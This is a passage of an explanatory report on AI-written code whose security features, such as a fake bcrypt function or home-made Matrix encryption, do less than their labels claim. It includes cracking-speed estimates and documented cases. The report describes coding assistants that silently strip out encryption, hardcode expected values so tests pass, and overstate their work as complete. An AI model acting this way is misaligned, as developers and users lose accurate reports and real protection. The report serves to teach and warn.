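# Fake cryptography and other hallucinated security features in AI-generated code

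## What security code promises and what counts as a hallucinated feature

Hallucinated security features are pieces of AI-written code that carry the name of a security feature, such as a password hash, encryption or a signature check, but do something weaker or nothing at all. Programmers now use language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, for software that protects passwords and private messages as well as for routine work. A made-up example in Python, a common programming language, shows the pattern:

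```python
def bcrypt_hash(password):
    """Hash a password with bcrypt."""
    return hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

bcrypt is a published method for storing passwords. SHA-256 is another published method with a different purpose, and this function runs SHA-256 alone. Its name and its description line are both false. It still runs without error, and a website built on it will let people in with the right password and turn them away with the wrong one. To see the harm, one has to know what each kind of security code is for.

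### What each feature should guarantee

A hash function turns an input of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest, and the same input always gives the same hash. GitHub's *Use of a broken or weak cryptographic hashing algorithm on sensitive data*, the manual page for one rule in a code-scanning tool, requires that someone who knows a hash cannot easily find the input that produced it or a different input with the same hash. SHA-256 meets both requirements. For example, a program can compare a certificate's SHA-256 hash with a known value to confirm that nobody has tampered with the certificate.

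Protecting passwords takes more than a hash function that is hard to reverse. A well-designed website stores only the hash of each password and, at login, hashes what the user typed and compares the two. Someone who steals the file of hashes can guess a password, hash the guess and look for a match, and can repeat this millions of times. Because people choose from a fairly small stock of passwords, a fast hash function helps the thief get through the likely ones quickly.

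A password hash is a deliberately slow one-way function that removes this advantage. According to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's digital identity guidelines, such a function takes a password, a salt and a cost factor, and is meant to make each guess take more computing resources for an attacker who holds the stolen file. The salt is random data, fresh for each password, which the site stores next to the hash. Without it, two users with the same password have the same hash, and an attacker can test a guess against every account in the file with a single computation. The cost factor, or work factor, sets how much time or memory one hash takes.

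If the thief tries G guesses against N accounts and each hash takes c seconds, the job takes G × c seconds without salts and G × N × c with them. *Best practices for password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, suggests that a work factor adding about a quarter of a second to a login may be acceptable. At that speed, trying ten million common passwords against one account takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, on a machine like the server. At a millionth of a second per hash, a modest speed for SHA-256 on an ordinary processor, the same guesses take ten seconds. Real attackers shorten both times by running many processors at once.

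A salt alone does not close that gap. GitHub's page marks SHA-256 as bad for passwords even with a salt, because it takes too little computation. *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme* (Provos and Mazières, 1999) introduced bcrypt and argued that any secure password scheme must require more computation as hardware improves. bcrypt therefore has an adjustable work factor, and each increase of one doubles the computation. A site stores a hash string that identifies the algorithm and contains its settings, the salt and the result. A string that begins with `$2b$12$` indicates bcrypt at work factor 12.

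bcrypt has aged, it should be said. Whited recommends a newer function, Argon2, for all new systems and advises against bcrypt except in old ones. But the same draft bars servers from login methods that would make them store passwords under a fast hash such as SHA-256. So a site that runs real bcrypt is somewhat behind current advice, while the site with the made-up function above has hardly any protection against guessing and believes it has bcrypt.

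Encryption is different because someone must be able to recover the original. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key so that only a holder of the key can read it. With some ciphers, however, an attacker can alter the scrambled text, and the recipient will decrypt the altered version without any warning. Authenticated encryption adds a short tag, computed from the key and the scrambled text, and decryption fails if either the text or the tag has changed. Two widely used authenticated schemes, AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, also need a nonce, a number that must never be used twice with the same key.

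End-to-end encryption means that only the people in a conversation have the keys, so the company whose servers carry the messages cannot read them. A digital signature shows who a message came from. The sender computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check must accept what the key's owner signed and reject everything else, including a genuine message in which someone has changed a single digit.

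Hash functions, ciphers and signature schemes are cryptographic primitives, which are basic building blocks with published definitions. A label such as "bcrypt" or "AES-256-GCM" is therefore either true or false for a given piece of code. Vaguer labels such as "secure storage" are harder to check.

### Why ordinary use does not reveal a failure

All of these guarantees concern what an attacker cannot do, so ordinary use, which involves no attacker, does not test them. A login works equally well with a strong or a weak hash, and a user could notice only that the weak one is slightly faster. A signature check that accepts everything will accept every genuine message. Two people using a chat service see the same messages whether or not the service encrypts them.

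This point long predates language models. *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* (Schneier, 1997) compares cryptography to a safe, whose owner can confirm that it opens with the right combination and still know nothing about how well it would resist a safecracker. "Weak cryptography looks the same on the shelf as strong cryptography," Schneier wrote. The version most relevant to code is in *Security in the Real World* (Schneier, 1999), where Schneier observed that you can watch a product encrypt and decrypt a file and have no idea whether it is secure.

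Programmers would call Schneier's file experiment a round-trip test, in which the code decrypts or checks its own output. It is one kind of functional test, which checks that a program gives the expected result on ordinary input. A security test checks that the program resists a stated attack or has a stated security property, for example by changing one byte of a signed message and confirming that the program rejects it. People who simply use a product as intended will almost never find a security flaw, though a tester may stumble on one. Schneier put it more strongly, saying that no amount of beta testing will find one. Finding a flaw deliberately takes a test written with the attack or the published definition in mind.

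Buyers and reviewers therefore rely on labels, and vendors were attaching false ones long before AI models wrote code. Schneier complained in the 1999 talk that most of the cryptography in the products he saw did not perform as advertised, and that a brochure naming respected algorithms did not show that a product was secure.

### The false claim and its neighbours

A security feature is hallucinated when its label does not match the code under it. The label can be a function name, a comment, the output format or the written summary that accompanies the code. The definition does not require intent to deceive, and it covers both code that does nothing and code that does something real but weaker, as `bcrypt_hash` does. Several other failures look similar and need a separate name.

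| Kind of failure | One-line example |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated security feature | A function called `verify_signature` answers "valid" to every message. |
| Cryptographic misuse | Real AES-256-GCM encrypts every message with the same nonce. |
| Control that nobody claimed | A web page shows any customer's invoice to any visitor, and nothing in the code mentions a permission check. |
| Invented software package | The program imports an encryption library that nobody has ever published. |
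| Marked placeholder | `verify_signature` stops the program with the error "not implemented yet". |

Cryptographic misuse is the problem most similar to a hallucinated security feature. In misuse, a real primitive is present, but the programmer or the model has used it wrongly. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) lists repeated nonces, keys written into the source code and weak randomness as flaws that can completely undo the protection in programs that compile and run without error. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds encryption with a fixed starting value and encryption without authentication.

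Whether a missing authentication tag counts as a hallucinated feature depends on what the code claims to do. A function that encrypts a message with a real cipher but adds no tag is a case of misuse, or of a missing safeguard, if it is named `encrypt`. The same code is a hallucinated security feature if it is named `authenticated_encrypt`, because the name describes authentication that the code doesn't perform. The two problems call for different reviews. Reviewers need to know a primitive's rules to catch misuse, but to catch a false claim they first have to check whether the primitive is there at all, which they are less likely to do when the name is familiar.

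An omission, such as the open invoice page, can do as much damage as either. But nobody who reads that code will wrongly believe it checks permissions, and anyone who looks for a check will find it missing.

Invented packages have little in common with hallucinated security features beyond the word "hallucination". *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a model's confident recommendation of software that does not exist in the public repositories from which programmers install it. Ordinarily the installation fails and the programmer finds out at once. The risk the paper describes is that an attacker notices a name that models keep inventing, publishes malware under it and waits for people to install it. A hallucinated security feature produces no error, and the harm it causes does not depend on anyone publishing a malicious package.

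The placeholder is the least stable of these categories, because it can become a hallucinated security feature without any change to the code. A stub is a function with the right name and inputs but an empty or trivial body, and writing stubs first is normal practice. If a stub halts with an error, anyone who calls it learns that the feature is missing. If it returns "valid" under the comment "TODO: add real check", a person who opens the file will see the warning, but a colleague who calls the function from somewhere else won't. The stub becomes a hallucinated security feature if the summary of the work then lists signature checking among the finished features.

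### The broader term "security hallucination"

Researchers have also begun to use a wider term, "security hallucination", whose definition does not mention labels. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from earlier work and defines it as a model-written program P that passes all of its functional tests but fails at least one of its security tests, written as Func(P) = 1 and Sec(P) = 0.

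Their opening example is a model that is asked to hash a user's password and writes `sha256(pw)`, with no salt. The code returns the expected digest and passes its functional test. It would fail a security test that Rahman and colleagues give as an example, which requires two hashes of the same password to differ, because unsalted SHA-256 always gives the same result for the same password. That makes the code a security hallucination, even though nothing in it is mislabeled as bcrypt. The call to SHA-256 is in plain view, and a reader who knows the subject can see the mistake immediately.

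The term "hallucinated security features" also covers many failures that have nothing to do with cryptography. Rahman and colleagues show a program by the model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B that calculates a user's arithmetic by passing the typed text to Python's `eval` function, which executes text as code. The program passes its unit tests but fails its security test. Some security tests check for requirements that the prompt never stated, so the term also includes protections that the model simply left out.

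Hallucinated security features only partly overlap with security hallucinations. Whether a program counts as a security hallucination depends on the tests written for it. If the made-up `bcrypt_hash` used a random salt, two hashes of the same password would differ and it would pass the example test, but its name would still be false and each password guess would still take little computation. Rahman and colleagues note that a test can miss a vulnerability. A count of security hallucinations is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of false security claims.

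*False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (Ren, 2026) uses the term "false security confidence" for nearly the same idea, and defines it as the state of a program that works but is insecure. Its rate is the number of such programs divided by the number of programs that work, because Ren wants the figure to describe the programs that people are most tempted to trust. The choice of denominator has a large effect. Suppose two models each write 100 programs, and 20 from each work but are insecure. If 40 of the first model's programs work and 80 of the second's do, the rates are 50% and 25%, although dividing by all programs gives 20% for both.

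Ren's paper presents a framework and contains no measurements, but it does distinguish the case closest to this report's subject. In that case, a user explicitly requests a security feature, such as encryption or access control, and the model appears to understand the goal but still writes vulnerable code. The `sha256(pw)` example is a borderline case because a request to hash a password implies a security goal without specifying the method.

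### How a model and a coding agent produce the code

A language model writes a program one token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of either) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the request and everything written so far, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. When the model reaches the body of `bcrypt_hash`, the function's name is already in the text and makes some continuations likelier than others. Nothing in this procedure runs bcrypt or checks that the finished body matches the name. A similar problem arises when a model makes up a password itself instead of calling a random number generator. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* reports that such passwords look strong but are fundamentally insecure, because predicting likely tokens is the opposite of drawing characters at random, and that coding agents choose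 them during development work without the user seeing it.

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reports on its work over many steps. It can therefore install the real bcrypt library and check its own function against it. It can also test only that the right password matches the stored hash and a wrong one does not, and a function labeled as bcrypt that actually uses SHA-256 will pass that test. The agent's closing report may then list bcrypt password hashing as done, with all tests passing. For a person who reads only the report, the function's name, its description, the test result and the summary all indicate that the code uses bcrypt, but the same model produced all four without running bcrypt.

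## A worked example: a password hash that is bcrypt in name only

A reviewer who opened the file would recognize that a function called `bcrypt_hash` was fake if it only called SHA-256 once. A fake is much more convincing if it keeps the parts of bcrypt that people recognize. Most of those parts add very little to bcrypt's strength, as a walk through the real function shows.

### How real bcrypt works

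Provos and Mazières built bcrypt on Blowfish, a cipher from 1993. Before Blowfish encrypts anything, it turns the key into a set of tables, a step called key setup. The header comment of oxicrypto_kdf's *bcrypt_kdf.rs*, a version of bcrypt written from scratch in Rust, lists the tables: one array of 18 numbers and four "S-boxes" of 256 numbers each. Each number is 32 bits long, so all 1,042 take up about 4 kilobytes.

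The tables start filled with digits of pi. Key setup mixes the key into the first array and then overwrites all the tables, two numbers at a time. It encrypts a block with the current tables, writes the result into the next two places, and encrypts again with the changed tables. One key setup therefore takes 521 encryptions, and because each depends on the one before, they can't run in parallel.

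A slow start is a nuisance in a cipher, but it is useful in a password hash, and bcrypt makes it far slower. With a cost of 12, the function does the following:

1. It takes the password and a random 128-bit salt and runs key setup once with both mixed in.
2. It repeats key setup 2^12 = 4,096 times, and each repetition consists of one pass with the password and one with the salt.
3. It encrypts the text "OrpheanBeholderScryDoubt" 64 times with the tables that result.
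4. It joins the cost, the salt and the encrypted text into one string.

Nearly all the computation happens in step 2. Steps 1 and 2 make 8,193 passes over the tables at 521 encryptions each, or about 4.27 million encryptions. The text in step 3 is 192 bits long and Blowfish encrypts 64 bits at a time, so encrypting the text 64 times takes 3 × 64 = 192 encryptions. That text, "OrpheanBeholderScryDoubt", is the most recognizable thing in bcrypt's source code, but encrypting it is only about one part in 22,000 of the computation. The text isn't secret, and another of the same length would protect passwords equally well, although the output would no longer match that of other bcrypt implementations.

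The finished string has 60 characters:

```
$2a$12$R9h/cIPz0gi.URNNX3kh2OPST9/PgBkqquzi.Ss7KIUgO2t0jWMUW
```

The first seven characters give the version (`2a` here, `2b` in newer software) and the cost. The next 22 hold the salt, and the last 31 hold the result. At login, the server reads the cost and the salt from this string, runs the same four steps on whatever the user typed, and compares the new result with the stored one.

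### A fake that keeps the appearance

The following Python code has bcrypt's function name, its parameters, its famous text, its salt and its string format. It computes salted SHA-256.

```python
import base64, hashlib, hmac, os

MAGIC = b"OrpheanBeholderScryDoubt"

def b64(data):
    return base64.b64encode(data, b"./").decode()

def bcrypt_hash(password, rounds=12, salt=None):
    """Hash a password with bcrypt at the given work factor."""
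    salt = salt or b64(os.urandom(16))[:22]
    data = salt.encode() + password.encode() + MAGIC
    digest = hashlib.sha256(data).digest()
    return f"$2b${rounds:02d}${salt}{b64(digest)[:31]}"

def bcrypt_verify(password, stored):
    fresh = bcrypt_hash(password, int(stored[4:6]), stored[7:29])
    return hmac.compare_digest(fresh, stored)
```

Some of this code is sound. `os.urandom(16)` generates a 128-bit random salt, the same size as bcrypt's. `bcrypt_verify` correctly recovers the salt from the stored string. It then compares the stored and recomputed strings with `hmac.compare_digest`, which takes the same time wherever they differ, so an attacker can't use timing to find the mismatch. A reviewer might take this comparison as a sign that the author was careful.

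The `MAGIC` constant adds no security. Bcrypt encrypts this text using tables that take a lot of computation to build, but the code here only appends it to the password before hashing. An attacker who has read the code can do the same with almost no extra computation.

The `rounds` parameter is also cosmetic, and it is the more harmful of the two. The function accepts it and copies it into the output but never uses it to compute the hash. With the same password and salt, `rounds=4` and `rounds=31` give the same final 31 characters in the same time.

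The helper `b64` and the two slices, `[:22]` and `[:31]`, are there to make the lengths match bcrypt's. The helper also uses the same 64 characters as bcrypt, but in a different order.

The fake has no Blowfish and no loop, so it has lost all of the 4.27 million encryptions that make a guess expensive.

The call to `sha256` is in plain view, but a reader could mistake it for part of a real bcrypt design they half remember. bcrypt ignores everything after the first 72 bytes of a password, so Passlib, a Python library for password hashing, offers a variant that runs the password through a SHA-256 step first and then passes the result to bcrypt. Unlike the fake, Passlib's variant does run bcrypt, and its strings begin with `$bcrypt-sha256$`, which distinguishes them from plain bcrypt strings. When the library's developers changed the SHA-256 step slightly, they also added a version number to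 the string.

The fake bcrypt is a made-up example. No published report seems to document a language model writing one like it, though unreported cases could exist in public source code. The limited evidence on current coding agents suggests that they normally use genuine password hashes. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents build the same web application in 12 sessions, without telling them how to store passwords. Claude Code used a bcrypt library in all six of its sessions. Codex used PBKDF2 in three and scrypt in three, both genuine password hashes that came with the programming language.

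Twelve sessions are too few to show that agents never produce a fake, and these agents had network access and permission to install anything. Codex also wrote its login token code from scratch in two of its six sessions, so an agent will sometimes write its own security code even when a library is available.

Weak password storage is far better documented than the false bcrypt label. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports 210 cases of badly protected credentials in model-written code, about 21% of all the vulnerabilities it identified. They include passwords in plain text, hashes without a salt, and SHA-256 used as a password hash.

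### What the attacker saves

Suppose a thief has one user's hash string and knows that the password is eight lowercase letters. There are 26^8, or about 2.1 × 10^11, such passwords.

Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports speeds that the security company Specops measured with Hashcat, a password-recovery program. The fastest chip tested, the RTX 5090 gaming graphics card, computed about 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes or 304,800 bcrypt hashes a second.

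The SHA-256 figure applies almost directly to the fake, because each guess takes about one hash. For an eight-letter password, the function hashes 22 + 8 + 24 = 54 bytes, which fit in a single SHA-256 block.

The bcrypt figure needs adjusting because Hashcat's standard benchmark uses a cost factor of 5. Each increase of 1 doubles the work, so a cost factor of 12 is 2^7 = 128 times slower.

```
Fake (SHA-256):
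  208,827,064,576 / 27,681,600,000 per second  =  7.5 seconds

Real bcrypt, cost 12:
  304,800 / 128                                =  2,381 guesses per second
  208,827,064,576 / 2,381 per second           =  87.7 million seconds

=  2.8 years
```

A question on the Hashcat forum provides a check on the scaling. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, maxdha (2025) worried that each card made only about 9,900 guesses a second when cracking a hash of cost 10, while benchmarks showed 294,000. Another user replied that going from cost 5 to cost 10 should divide the speed by 32, to about 9,200. The cards were slightly faster than that. Scaling from the measured speed instead gives 2.7 years for the eight-letter search.

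Both times are for the complete search, and on average a thief finds a randomly chosen password halfway through. The ratio between them is about 11.6 million, close to 26^5, the number of five-letter strings. Replacing bcrypt with the fake therefore weakens a password about as much as deleting five random letters from it, so an eight-letter password under the fake lasts about as long as a three-letter password under real bcrypt.

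Eight lowercase letters make a weak password even with real bcrypt. A thief with a hundred cards could try every combination in ten days, and one card could try a list of ten million common passwords against a single account in about 70 minutes. The slow hash matters most when the thief wants many accounts. If there are a million accounts, each with its own salt, trying the same list against all of them would take one card 133 years with real bcrypt and six minutes with the fake.

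### Two variants that are harder to dismiss

The fake above contains nothing of bcrypt's computation. A more plausible error is to write all of bcrypt correctly and misread one number. The word "rounds" invites this. In Passlib, `rounds=12` means 2^12 passes. In his forum post, maxdha used the same word for the number of passes and described a hash of cost 10 as having 1,024 rounds. Blowfish itself also has 16 rounds inside every encryption. So a person or a model who writes the function by hand could easily produce the first of these lines where the second belongs:

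```python
for _ in range(rounds):         # 12 passes
for _ in range(2 ** rounds):    # 4,096 passes
```

The function then does 341 times less work than its label implies, and the eight-letter search takes about three days instead of 2.8 years. If the loop runs SHA-256 instead of Blowfish, the search takes 90 seconds. This version is harder to spot than the first fake because `rounds` now changes the running time.

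It is still a false label rather than a weak setting, because no genuine bcrypt string can represent 12 passes. Standard bcrypt accepts only powers of two as the number of passes, as Auth Global's *Crypto.G3P.BCrypt* (2024) notes when explaining why its own protocol could not use the standard interface.

Real bcrypt can also be weak, but in a way that the stored hashes reveal. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25582 · Npm · Flowise* (2026) reports that Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, ran bcrypt at a default cost factor of 5, or 32 passes. The advisory gives an attacker's speed at that setting as about 300,000 guesses a second, compared with 10,000 at its recommended minimum of 10. A bcrypt string includes its cost factor, so anyone who looks at Flowise's stored hashes can find this serious weakness.

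The other variant puts the label of Argon2, the newer function that current advice prefers, on a different password hash:

```python
def argon2id_hash(password, m=65536, t=3, p=4):
    """Hash a password with Argon2id, using 64 MiB of memory."""
    salt = os.urandom(16)
    key = hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password.encode(), salt, 210_000)
    return f"$argon2id$v=19$m={m},t={t},p={p}${b64(salt)[:22]}${b64(key)[:43]}"
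```

Argon2 slows down guessing mainly by requiring a lot of memory. The setting `m=65536` means 64 mebibytes (MiB), and inntend's *Secrets in JavaScript* points out that an attacker's graphics card then needs 64 MiB for every guess in progress. An RTX 5090 has about 32,000 MiB, enough for roughly 500 guesses at a time. This code actually runs PBKDF2 and only writes the values `m`, `t` and `p` into the string. PBKDF2 repeats a SHA-256 computation many times but uses almost no memory, so thousands of processors on the card can each work on a separate guess.

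A programmer could naturally make this substitution. The cryptography interface built into web browsers offers PBKDF2 but not Argon2, scrypt or bcrypt, as inntend complains. If someone asks for Argon2 in a browser and also forbids new packages, the built-in tools can't meet the request.

The severity depends on the iteration count. Codex chose the 210,000 used here in Ong and Vikati's sessions, where the code labelled the hash PBKDF2. At two SHA-256 blocks per iteration, an RTX 5090 could make at most about 66,000 guesses a second and would need 37 days to search the eight-letter passwords. CodeQL's *Use of an inappropriate cryptographic hashing algorithm on passwords*, a manual page for GitHub's code-scanning tool, lists PBKDF2 among the acceptable choices for password storage. The function therefore produces a real password hash, though without the memory requirement that the label implies.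 But if the code passed Argon2's `t=3` to PBKDF2 as the iteration count, the search would take 45 seconds.

The table lists these cases for one RTX 5090. Specops measured the speeds for 32 passes of bcrypt and for a single SHA-256, and the other speeds are scaled from those measurements.

| Stored string begins with | What the code runs | Guesses per second | All eight-letter passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
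| `$2b$12$` | Real bcrypt, 4,096 passes | 2,381 | 2.8 years |
| `$argon2id$` | PBKDF2, 210,000 iterations | about 66,000 | 37 days |
| `$2b$05$` | Real bcrypt, 32 passes | 304,800 | 8 days |
| `$2b$12$` | bcrypt's key setup, 12 passes | about 800,000 | 3 days |
| `$2b$12$` | SHA-256, 12 passes | 2.3 billion | 90 seconds |
| `$argon2id$` | PBKDF2, 3 iterations | 4.6 billion | 45 seconds |
| `$2b$12$` | SHA-256, once | 27.7 billion | 7.5 seconds |

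### How the label misleads people later

The table describes an attacker who knows what the code does. The people who run the site may not know this, and they base decisions on the stored strings for years.

A site that moves to a stronger password hash can't convert its old hashes directly, because it doesn't have the passwords. It usually waits until each user logs in, then hashes the password with the new function. An advisory on Docker Scout, a service that lists software vulnerabilities, describes a product that had stored passwords as SHA-256 hashes. Its developers switched to scrypt and had the software replace each old hash at the user's next login, which they could do because they knew the old hashes were SHA-256.

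A rule such as "rehash everything below bcrypt cost 12" selects none of the fake hashes. If the site later raises `rounds` to 14, the new strings begin with `$2b$14$` but are as fast to attack as the old ones.

Suppose instead that a developer replaces the homemade function with a real bcrypt library, perhaps only to tidy up the code. The library's hashes don't match the ones the fake stored, so every existing user's correct password fails. The developer will probably conclude that the new library is broken and put the old function back. Even a developer who understands the problem has to keep the fake for checking old passwords while using real bcrypt for new ones. Both kinds of hash begin with `$2b$12$`, so the developer must either add a separate marker to the database to tell them apart or have the code try both functions at each login.

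An auditor who is told that the site stores passwords with "bcrypt, cost 12" can look at a few database rows, find strings that match, and miss the fake. For Flowise, the same check would have shown a cost of 5. Checking a known password against its stored hash with an independent bcrypt library would expose the fake immediately, but an auditor would only do this if they already suspected a problem.

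The false label does the most damage after a breach, when the company has to estimate how long a thief would need to recover its users' passwords and decide whether to make everyone choose a new one that day. In the example with a million accounts, the company would believe that running through the common passwords takes 133 years on one card, when it takes six minutes. It might also tell users that their passwords were protected with bcrypt, and some would reasonably decide not to change the same password elsewhere.

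A false label can delay the thief too. Someone who steals only the database will see `$2b$12$` and set Hashcat to bcrypt, but no guess will match. The delay ends once the thief gets the source code, which is often on the same servers. A thief who had an account on the site could also notice that Hashcat fails on a password they already know, and suspect that the strings aren't bcrypt hashes.

The dating site Ashley Madison hashed its users' passwords with bcrypt. But according to Schneier (2015), in *Programming Errors Weaken bcrypt Hashes of Ashley Madison Passwords*, two programming mistakes made millions of them easy to recover. Humans made these mistakes, but the case shows that people can greatly overestimate how well passwords are protected if they look only at the bcrypt hashes.

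### When a fast hash is good enough

This argument assumes that the hashed value is guessable, as passwords usually are because people choose them. It mostly doesn't apply to a long random string, and that difference is central to a dispute over a library from the internet company Cloudflare.

The library, workers-oauth-provider, contains code written with a language model. It implements OAuth, a standard that lets one application use a person's account on another without learning the password. Each application that registers receives a client secret, which works like a password for software, and the library stores a SHA-256 hash of it. Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* argues that SHA-256 gives too little protection against an attacker who has stolen the hashes, and recommends PBKDF2 for its adjustable work factor. The article's author is Ory's founder and chief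 technology officer. Ory sells a competing product and gains if readers distrust Cloudflare's library, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

Ory concedes that the risk is lower for long, random, machine-generated secrets. A secret with 128 random bits has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. A billion RTX 5090 cards, each making 27.7 billion guesses a second, would need about 390 billion years to try them all. PBKDF2 would make the search a few hundred thousand times longer, which makes no practical difference, and the server would have to do the extra work every time an application presented its secret. Ory also worries that an attacker could find a different secret with the same hash, but SHA-256 is designed to prevent that. This criticism therefore looks weak as long as the library's secrets are long and random.

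Another of Ory's complaints is closer to a false label. It concerns a constant called `WRAPPING_KEY_HMAC_KEY`, which the library uses to help encrypt the data attached to each access token, the string that an application presents to prove it has permission. The constant's value is in the public source code, so anyone can read it. Ory acknowledges that the value doesn't unlock anything by itself, because the encryption also depends on the token. But an attacker who gets a token can decrypt its data, whereas if the key were secret, they would need both the token and the key. A reader who trusted the constant's name would expect a second layer of protection that the library doesn't have.

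The SHA-256 hash doesn't have this problem, because the code calls it SHA-256 and anyone can work out whether it is enough. That depends on where the client secrets come from. If administrators can choose their own, some will pick secrets that are easy to guess, such as a word and a year. If a coding agent makes up the secret itself, the risk is the same one Irregular reported for passwords.

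## Documented cases: missing encryption, permission checks and identity checks

The fake bcrypt function is an illustration, but there are published accounts of real software in which other security features did less than people claimed. Three are detailed enough to show what people claimed, what the code did and what changed afterwards. They cover a set of experiments by the campaign group Privacy International, a demonstration server on Cloudflare's blog, and a messaging app called Bitchat. AI tools wrote nearly all the code in the first case and an unknown share in the second. In the third, nobody has shown that AI wrote the faulty part.

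The first two cases involve Matrix, an open standard for chat. Each user has an account on a server called a homeserver, and homeservers run by different people exchange messages, much as email servers do. The app on the user's phone or computer, called a client, encrypts messages so that no server can read them. The homeserver checks who may join a conversation and what they may do there.

### A chat client that lost its encryption

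Privacy International's *Bad Vibes* describes four programs built with AI coding assistants. An experienced developer made a Matrix homeserver, a Matrix client and a health app, and a novice made a website for reviewing hiking trails. They built these to see what the assistants would write, so there is little doubt about where the code came from. But the write-up doesn't list which assistant built which program, so readers can't use it to judge a particular model.

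The client was supposed to look like MSN Messenger, a chat program from around 2000. Its first version sent every message unencrypted, so anyone with access to the server could have read them. Matrix allows unencrypted messages, and many large public rooms use them, but the standard also specifies end-to-end encryption for conversations that need it.

The developer pointed this out and asked for end-to-end encryption. The assistant invented its own scheme instead of following the Matrix standard or using another established method. Cryptographers advise against this because a new scheme hasn't been through the years of attempted attacks that published methods have survived. The scheme's strength is unknown because Privacy International didn't test it.

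One defect that did show up in use was that only someone with the same client could read the messages, whereas Matrix encryption is supposed to work between any two clients that support it. A home-made scheme passes a round-trip test, since the client can decrypt whatever it has encrypted, but it fails when the other person uses different software. As with the fake bcrypt function, the error stays hidden as long as the program only processes its own output.

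The developer then asked specifically for the Matrix standard, and the assistant chose Olm. Privacy International describes Olm as a protocol that Matrix deprecated in 2024, but Matrix retired an old software library for Olm, not the protocol itself. The library's replacement, Vodozemac, implements the same protocol. The criticism still holds, because a new program shouldn't depend on a security library that its makers no longer maintain.

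The most serious failure in this account came when the developer raised these problems. The assistant began to remove the encryption altogether, without saying so, and the client went back to sending plain text. The client still appeared to work, and a user who couldn't read the code would have had no way to know that the protection was gone.

Deleting the encryption could easily look like a fix. Half-working encryption causes visible errors, such as messages that the recipient can't open. Removing it makes those errors disappear, and every message arrives. Matrix servers also accept unencrypted messages, so no other part of the system would have reported an error. If the developer had set up the test room to reject plain text, the deletion would have stopped the chat, making the problem obvious immediately.

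The assistant also gave inaccurate accounts of its work and left faulty code in place after the developer had identified the exact problem. Privacy International doesn't quote these accounts, so it's hard to tell whether they were plainly false or just vague.

After much more prompting, the assistant started to add Vodozemac but never finished. The only encrypted messages the client ever sent used the home-made scheme.

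### A server identity that was always the same

In the same experiments, the assistant quickly produced a very large amount of code for the homeserver and assured the developer that it was a "100% complete implementation". But the program kept much of its data only in working memory, which is lost when a program stops, instead of in a database.

A homeserver signs what it sends so that other servers can confirm the sender. It should generate its signing keys once, at random, and store them. The assistant's server stored nothing, yet it generated the same cryptographic identity each time it started. Privacy International doesn't explain how, but a program that produces the same "random" key each time must be starting from a fixed value.

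Every copy of the software would therefore have had the same keys, including the private key, so anyone who installed it could have forged signatures from other users' servers. The signatures could still be valid. In the terms used earlier, this is cryptographic misuse, because the signature scheme is real but the key is fixed. The word "identity" is also misleading, since a shared key can't distinguish one server from another.

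A developer might check that a server stores its identity properly by restarting it and confirming that the key hasn't changed. This server passes that obvious test despite its fault, which only appears when someone installs the software on two machines and compares their keys.

The developer asked the assistant to write tests for its own work, and this made things worse. When code failed, the assistant often left the fault alone and wrote the expected values into the program, so that the tests would pass. A made-up example in Python shows how little this takes:

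```python
def event_hash(event):
    if event["id"] == "$test1":     # the event used in the test
        return "Zx81kQ"             # the answer the test expects
    return ""
```

The test calls this function with the event `$test1` and passes because the function returns the right answer. For every other event, the function returns an empty string. A report that all tests pass is true, but it is not evidence that the server works.

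The server also contained several versions of the same function, and different parts of the program called different versions. A developer who fixes a security flaw in one version may reasonably believe the problem is solved while the others remain in use.

### Unsalted passwords in a simpler program

The assistant did better on the health app, which was an easier task. Users could record their medicines, doses, blood pressure, weight and anxiety scores, and share summaries with a carer. Login and registration worked, and administrators could protect their accounts with a second login step.

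But the app stored passwords without a salt, so a thief could have tested each guess against all users at once. Privacy International doesn't name the hash function. Standard bcrypt and Argon2 libraries normally generate a salt themselves, so a missing one suggests that the assistant called a general-purpose hash function directly. Privacy International also doesn't report that the app advertised salted or bcrypt-protected passwords, so on this evidence the flaw is weak password storage, which is common, rather than a false claim about it.

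The app also let administrators see users' combined data by default. That may have been a poor access policy for medical information, but it was explicit in the code.

The explanations that came with the code for the novice's website were either vague or full of jargon, and the assistant was reluctant to admit a mistake even when the novice asked directly whether it had made one. The novice could only ask the assistant, unlike the experienced developer, who discovered the missing encryption by understanding the code. Privacy International's introduction attributes hidden flaws to every project, but it doesn't name a specific security flaw in the novice's website.

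All of this happened in experiments, and the write-up mentions no harm to real users. It also does not report that anyone fixed the server's keys or the health app's passwords.

### Cloudflare's Matrix homeserver

A similar gap between description and code appeared on the blog of the internet company Cloudflare in January 2026. *Building a serverless, post-quantum Matrix homeserver*, a post by its employee Nick Kuntz dated 27 January, presented a Matrix homeserver that ran on Workers, Cloudflare's service for running programs without managing a server. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the README (introductory page) for the project's public code first described the homeserver as "production-grade", meaning ready for real users.

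Kuntz wrote that the project had carried over Matrix's core logic, including event authorization, room state resolution and cryptographic verification. In Matrix, everything that happens in a room is an event, such as sending a message, renaming the room or banning a member. Each member has a numeric power level that determines which events they may send. Event authorization checks that the sender was allowed to send the event. State resolution is how servers that have received conflicting events, such as a ban and a simultaneous promotion of the same person, arrive at the same result.

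InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Matrix Homeserver Demo Sparks Debate over AI-Generated Code Claims* reports that state resolution was missing and that critical parts of the code contained comments such as "TODO: Check authorization". A simplified, made-up function shows what such a comment means in practice:
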